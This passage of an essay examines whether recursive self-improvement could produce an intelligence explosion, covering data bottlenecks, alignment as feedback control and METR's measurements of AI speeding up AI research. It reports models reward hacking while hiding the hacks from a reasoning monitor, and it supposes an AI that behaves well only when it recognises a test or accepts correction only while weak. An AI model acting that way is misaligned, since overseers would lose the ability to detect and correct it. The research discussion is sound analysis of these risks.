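If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted hacking-related terms would have shown a large improvement.

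In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the fall, although the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison.

### Alignment as a feedback control problem

Alignment is the task of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want. One common view is that developers must give an AI exactly the right values before recursive self-improvement begins, because small errors could grow with each new version. Some researchers reply that this is like sending a spacecraft to Mars with no means of steering. Over a straight path of 225 million kilometres, a spacecraft launched a tenth of a degree off course would miss by about 390,000 kilometres. Real spacecraft arrive because engineers measure and correct their course along the way.

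These researchers propose treating alignment the same way. Safety tests, simulated attacks and tools that examine a model's internal workings would serve as sensors. Developers would correct errors through further training or by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. They would start with a model that already behaves fairly well and pause after each round of improvement to test and correct it, which would prevent the delays that can make a control loop unstable. They would not need an exact theory of how each round changes the model, just as a thermostat works without a theory of how air moves around a room.

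Critics object that nobody knows how to specify the set point or measure the distance from it. If developers had an accurate measure of alignment, they could train the model on it directly and would hardly need control theory. If the measure is inaccurate, the controller will remove the measured error and leave the rest. Rough measurements can still be enough, as the data-rate theorem shows, but only if they capture the errors that are growing.

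Another objection is that simple controllers work best when small changes have small effects, whereas an ability gained through self-improvement might suddenly change an AI's behaviour. Tests of one version would then be a poor guide to how the next one behaves.

Some pessimists also reject the idea that small errors build up. They expect an early AI to have the wrong goals already, and to accept correction only while it is too weak to resist. Control theory usually treats sensor errors as random or limited in size. But if an AI behaved well whenever it recognised a test, the measured error in those tests would be zero, however large the true error was. Feedback control would then need tests that the AI can't recognise, or measurements that it can't influence.

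*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* points out that self-improvement alters the mechanisms that keep an agent reliable. It argues that developers may gain more from making the reward model accurate than from spending the same effort on the agent. It also recommends a fast inner loop that protects existing skills and a slower outer loop that revises the agent's goals or limits only after repeated failures. The outer loop still needs a standard for deciding when a goal has failed, so this design moves the problem of drift to the slower loop.

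### What could serve as a fixed reference?

Held-out tests, which play no part in training, are the simplest option, but they become less independent each time someone uses them to choose between versions. Suppose 80 agents can each solve 30% of a certain kind of task. On a test of 50 such tasks, the luckiest agent would score about 46%, but it would probably score around 30% on a new set. Such luck may explain part of the difference between the Darwin Gödel Machine's 38.0% on its 50 Polyglot tasks and 30.7% on the full set.

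An unchanged earlier version of the system can't drift, but it keeps its original mistakes and may be unable to evaluate the work of a much better successor. Which version the developer uses for comparison also matters. If every new version has to keep at least 99% of its predecessor's safety score, the score can still fall to about 60% of its original value after 50 versions. Comparing each version with the first would reveal the decline.

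Human judgement is the natural reference when the goal is to do what people want. But people are slow, and they may miss mistakes in work they don't understand. The system's output can also change their preferences. If users read 250-word answers for years, they may come to prefer that length, and their ratings would not show whether the system had caused the preference.

The physical world is harder for a system to rewrite than its own evaluator. If a bridge collapses, it has failed even if the design software predicted that it would stand. But a system learns about the world through instruments, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains how these can mislead a robot. An automatic check may record a successful grasp because it can't sense that the object is slipping, and training then reinforces the faulty movement. Calibration drifts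 and grippers wear out, and restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't repair a broken object. Physical measurements also can't determine what people want, such as whether a town wants a bridge.

Two references can catch more errors than one if they fail for different reasons. If each independently misses 10% of errors, only 1% get past both. In Google's training run, a second monitor reading the same reasoning would probably have missed many of the same silent hacks. Features of the solutions revealed the problem because they didn't depend on what the model wrote about its work.

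## Do these limits rule out an intelligence explosion inside a data centre?

The limits from information theory and control theory do not rule out an intelligence explosion inside a data centre, because a data centre can run its own experiments in AI research. They do imply that an AI receiving nothing from outside could not find out how a new drug affects people, however intelligent it became. Whether an explosion would happen depends largely on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, which neither theory settles.

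### Good's argument

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and the process behind it is called recursive self-improvement.

A system can improve many times without getting better at improving itself. AlphaZero became much better at chess without becoming any better at designing chess programs. Zenil and colleagues stress that Good's argument needs recursive progress, in which greater ability improves the process that produces ability.

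The philosopher Nick Bostrom later described the process with a simple equation:

dI/dt = O/R.

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort put into improving it, and R is its resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. If the system works on itself, O rises with I. Benthall (2015) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that R may rise too, because a system is likely to find the easy improvements first.

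Suppose O = I + 1, where the 1 is the work of an outside team, and I starts at 1. The table compares three ways R could change. R starts at 2 in each case, so intelligence at first grows by one unit a year.

| Resistance to improvement | Intelligence after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2.3 | 296 |
| Rises with the square root of I + 1 | 2.1 | 24 |
| Rises in proportion to I + 1 | 2.0 | 11 |

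Growth is exponential in the first row and steady in the last. In the middle row, growth still speeds up, but much less than in the first. After one year, the three cases are hard to tell apart.

### Benthall's limits on prediction

Benthall argues that prediction is essential to intelligence and that a system can do little to improve its predictions by changing itself. The argument uses an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates these probabilities as data arrive.

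An AI that predicts which patients will respond to a drug could improve in four ways. It could calculate its updates more accurately, until they are exact. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better prior probabilities, but Benthall holds that it can't choose these intelligently, because any evidence for changing them would count as data. It could also collect better data. This last kind of improvement has no fixed limit, but it requires contact with patients.

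Benthall concludes that a self-improving system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that regulators who control these may matter more than the people who design algorithms. Benthall rejects Bostrom's scenario outright in the paper's abstract, but in the discussion calls the reasoning "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

Commenters under *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a forum thread where Benthall shared the paper, objected that a limit on self-improvement may lie far above human ability. Mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both stop growing, but the nuclear explosion is much more dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that resistance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence to prevent an intelligence explosion, and that Benthall gives little support for this. The middle row of the table shows why a slower rise is not enough.

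The same commenter disputed the claim about priors. Real reasoners have limited memory and time, so much of their skill lies in finding good approximations, which they can improve by working "in a box". This objection is sound. A physicist might discover by calculation alone that a complicated theory and a simple one make the same predictions, and then expect the simple one to work in other cases too. Benthall's ideal reasoner would have known from the start that the predictions matched, so the model leaves out the main way thinking helps.

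Limited data could still slow an explosion, as the commenter accepted. But an AI with internet access would have more data than it could process in any reasonable time.

### Is an intelligence explosion like perpetual motion?

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence suspects that a more basic law would prevent an intelligence explosion. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2025) compares today's investment in superintelligence to an imaginary 1925 in which every carmaker promises a car that needs no fuel. Lawrence expects AI to transform the world as cars did, but his comparison is about a superintelligence "singularity".

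The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion machines. One known link between those laws and computation is Landauer's principle, under which erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Current AI chips use roughly 10⁻¹² joules for one arithmetic operation, hundreds of millions of times as much, so this limit leaves plenty of room for improvement. A data centre also draws electricity continuously, so it is not a perpetual motion machine.

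Lawrence's own theory concerns an "inaccessible game", a mathematical system that exchanges no information with anything outside it. The main assumption is that the entropies of its separate parts always add up to the same total, C. It follows that

I + H = C,

where I now measures how strongly the parts are correlated and H is the entropy of the whole. Two fair coins that always match have 1 bit each, so C = 2. Together they have only 1 bit of entropy, which leaves 1 bit of correlation. The game moves towards the highest possible H, so the coins end up unrelated, with H = 2 and I = 0.

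If an isolated AI followed these rules, it might gradually lose the correlations that make up its knowledge. But nobody has shown that AI training follows them, and engineers design computers that use energy to resist this kind of decay.

Lawrence acknowledges that much remains unproved. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, a post from January 2026, Lawrence considers an imaginary being that predicts everything from complete laws, complete data and unlimited computation, and asks whether proving one of these unattainable would show that such intelligence is impossible. Lawrence's answer is "I don't know". In *Information and Intelligence*, a talk from October, Lawrence (2026) still presents the comparison with perpetual motion as a question and says that the theory fails if its conservation assumption is wrong. Even a successful proof might rule out only a perfect predictor, whereas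 an intelligence explosion needs machines better than people at research.

### Recursion without a criterion

Zenil and colleagues make a narrower claim, that recursion counts as improvement only if something independent of the system's current beliefs determines which changes are better. They argue that generative models have made proposals extremely easy to produce, so the difficult part is now deciding which to keep.

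They tested this with small learners that had to identify hidden programs from the sequences those programs produced. One learner used only its own predictions as further evidence. The other two could check with an outside verifier, one asking random questions and the other choosing the most useful ones. The table shows the results after 14 cycles.

| Source of further evidence | Accuracy | Hidden programs identified |
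|---|---|---|
| The learner's own predictions | 53.8% | 2% |
| Random outside checks | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| Outside checks that the learner chose | 100% | 100% |

All three learners stayed perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so the first one couldn't detect its failure by checking for consistency. A learner can't use its own guesses to tell which of several programs is right if all of them fit the original evidence. The learner that chose its questions (last row) needed about five cycles on average to identify a program, while the one with random checks needed about seven. A more capable system may therefore need fewer outside checks because it can choose better ones.

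This thesis sets a condition for an intelligence explosion but does not rule one out, and a trusted benchmark can meet that condition. But Zenil and colleagues note that an intelligence explosion would probably require the evaluators themselves to improve, which brings back the problem of drift.

### What a data centre can measure

Suppose an AI proposes a change to how language models learn. It can train one small model with the change and one without, then compare how well they predict text neither has seen. The AI doesn't know the result in advance, and its confidence in the idea has no effect on which model does better.

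The code, the data and the random numbers already determine most of what a training run shows, but doing the run may be the only practical way to find out what that is. Some results also provide new information about the physical world, such as how quickly a program runs on a certain chip or how often the chips fail.

In control theory's terms, the data centre contains both the plant (the system being controlled) and the sensor that measures it. In medicine and politics, however, the plant includes patients or voters, who are outside the data centre. An AI could simulate them, but the simulation would only reflect what its model already predicted.

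These internal measurements have limits of their own:

- **Relevance:** a model may predict text better without becoming more useful to people. Benchmarks can measure usefulness more directly, but people usually choose them.
- **Time:** if a full-sized training run takes three months, an AI that needs each result before planning the next can do only four a year, however fast it thinks.
- **Scale:** an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so cheap experiments can mislead.

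### How much can existing data yield?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that data limit intelligence much less than people assume, because people extract so little from what they observe. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, he claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

The frames could not confirm general relativity, because its predictions for a falling apple differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, which a webcam can't detect. But the history of physics partly supports Yudkowsky's wider point. Astronomers had reported an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit more than 50 years before Einstein's theory accounted for it, so existing data contained evidence for a theory nobody had thought of yet.

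Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes how an AI might learn to use data much more efficiently. The scenario has three stages:

1. AI systems become as good as human researchers at AI research.
2. Working inside a data centre, they improve AI software faster and faster, and discover a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does, or fewer.
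3. AI companies use that algorithm to learn other jobs from a modest amount of outside data.

For example, if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI could learn from over 300 years of experience in that job. Forethought expects AI to learn to automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of the second stage.

A learning algorithm developed on digital tasks might fail in the physical world. Forethought replies that algorithms transfer much better than trained networks. AlphaZero's chess network can't play Go, but the same algorithm can learn either game. Developers could also look for an algorithm that works on coding and mathematics, then test it on very different tasks, such as video games and accounting software.

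This scenario is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the third stage brings in outside data. A better algorithm may need fewer examples to learn a general skill, but it still needs just as much information to learn an unpredictable fact, such as a random door code.

Forethought expects two problems to slow the second stage. Today, developers can improve training data by paying human experts or copying human-made software, but AI that surpasses those experts will have to create better examples itself. AI will also know less about techniques it has just invented, because people won't have written millions of pages about them.

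Neither problem would necessarily stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still speeds up. But this depends on the slowdown factor staying the same. If it doubled at each step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, each improvement would take 18 months. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant factor, but no measurements of it.

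A more serious obstacle, according to Forethought, is that some improvements to AI software work only in models trained with more computing power, which can't grow quickly during a software-driven explosion. Forecasters use r to mean the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If fixed computing power cut r from 1.4 to 0.7, each doubling would take longer than the last. Forethought says this obstacle could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion, but classes it as a shortage of computing power, not data.

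### The case for a data bottleneck

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports the views of several people who expect data to cause longer delays. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI research involves many skills that people learn only through experience, such as choosing promising experiments and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, Reed would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and further delays while AI companies learned to use the recordings. He thinks such problems could add several years.

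Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI models. One of its projects trains models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Building those environments requires expert attackers, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warns that going too fast will just "produce slop".

Self-driving cars are another reason for caution. AlphaZero needed only hours to master chess, but self-driving cars have taken decades because each round of learning involves driving on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous.

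The two sides disagree less than they may seem to. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the first stage, in which AI learns to do AI research. Reed's example of TSMC concerns chipmaking, which a software-only explosion would not require. The self-driving example is strong evidence about the third stage but weaker evidence about the second, because a failed training run wastes computing power but doesn't endanger anyone on the road.

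Human learning is evidence that much better algorithms are possible. According to Transformer, a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. But the teenager also draws on years of learning how objects and people move, and on a brain shaped by evolution, so 20 hours understates the information involved.

Transformer also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expected AI to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field. Patel has since become more confident of fast progress. In his November 2026 essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it has improved so quickly at mathematics. However, mathematics is an unusually favourable case because proof checkers can verify proofs automatically.

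### Where automated AI research stands

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

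Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence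 that METR found most informative.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their own measurements.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents completed without human help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 4–8 hours that agents completed without human help | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic's AI research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

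The hours are estimates of how long a person would take. The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a project needed five tasks in a row and an agent had a 46% chance of completing each, it would finish the project without help only 2% of the time. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development".

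Anthropic's figure comes from its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how much of the work AI did, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the level of automation. The evaluator may share the first model's blind spots. No category of work was fully autonomous.

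These results are good evidence that AI is helping to build better AI, which is the first step in Good's argument. They provide much less evidence about whether a sealed data centre could do the same. People still choose research goals and supervise the agents, and they selected many of the benchmarks that define progress. AI companies also spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer.

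The measurements also can't show whether an explosion has begun. One year of faster progress fits all three rows of the growth table, including the one in which growth never accelerates again. Because METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, it may overstate progress on work that is harder to check.

A more direct test would keep computing power, staff and outside data fixed while AI agents did the research. Evaluators would measure each new model on tasks the agents had never seen, and check how many examples it needed to learn an unfamiliar job. If improvements kept arriving faster, larger budgets and new outside data could not be the cause. If the models also needed far fewer examples, Forethought's second stage would look much more likely.
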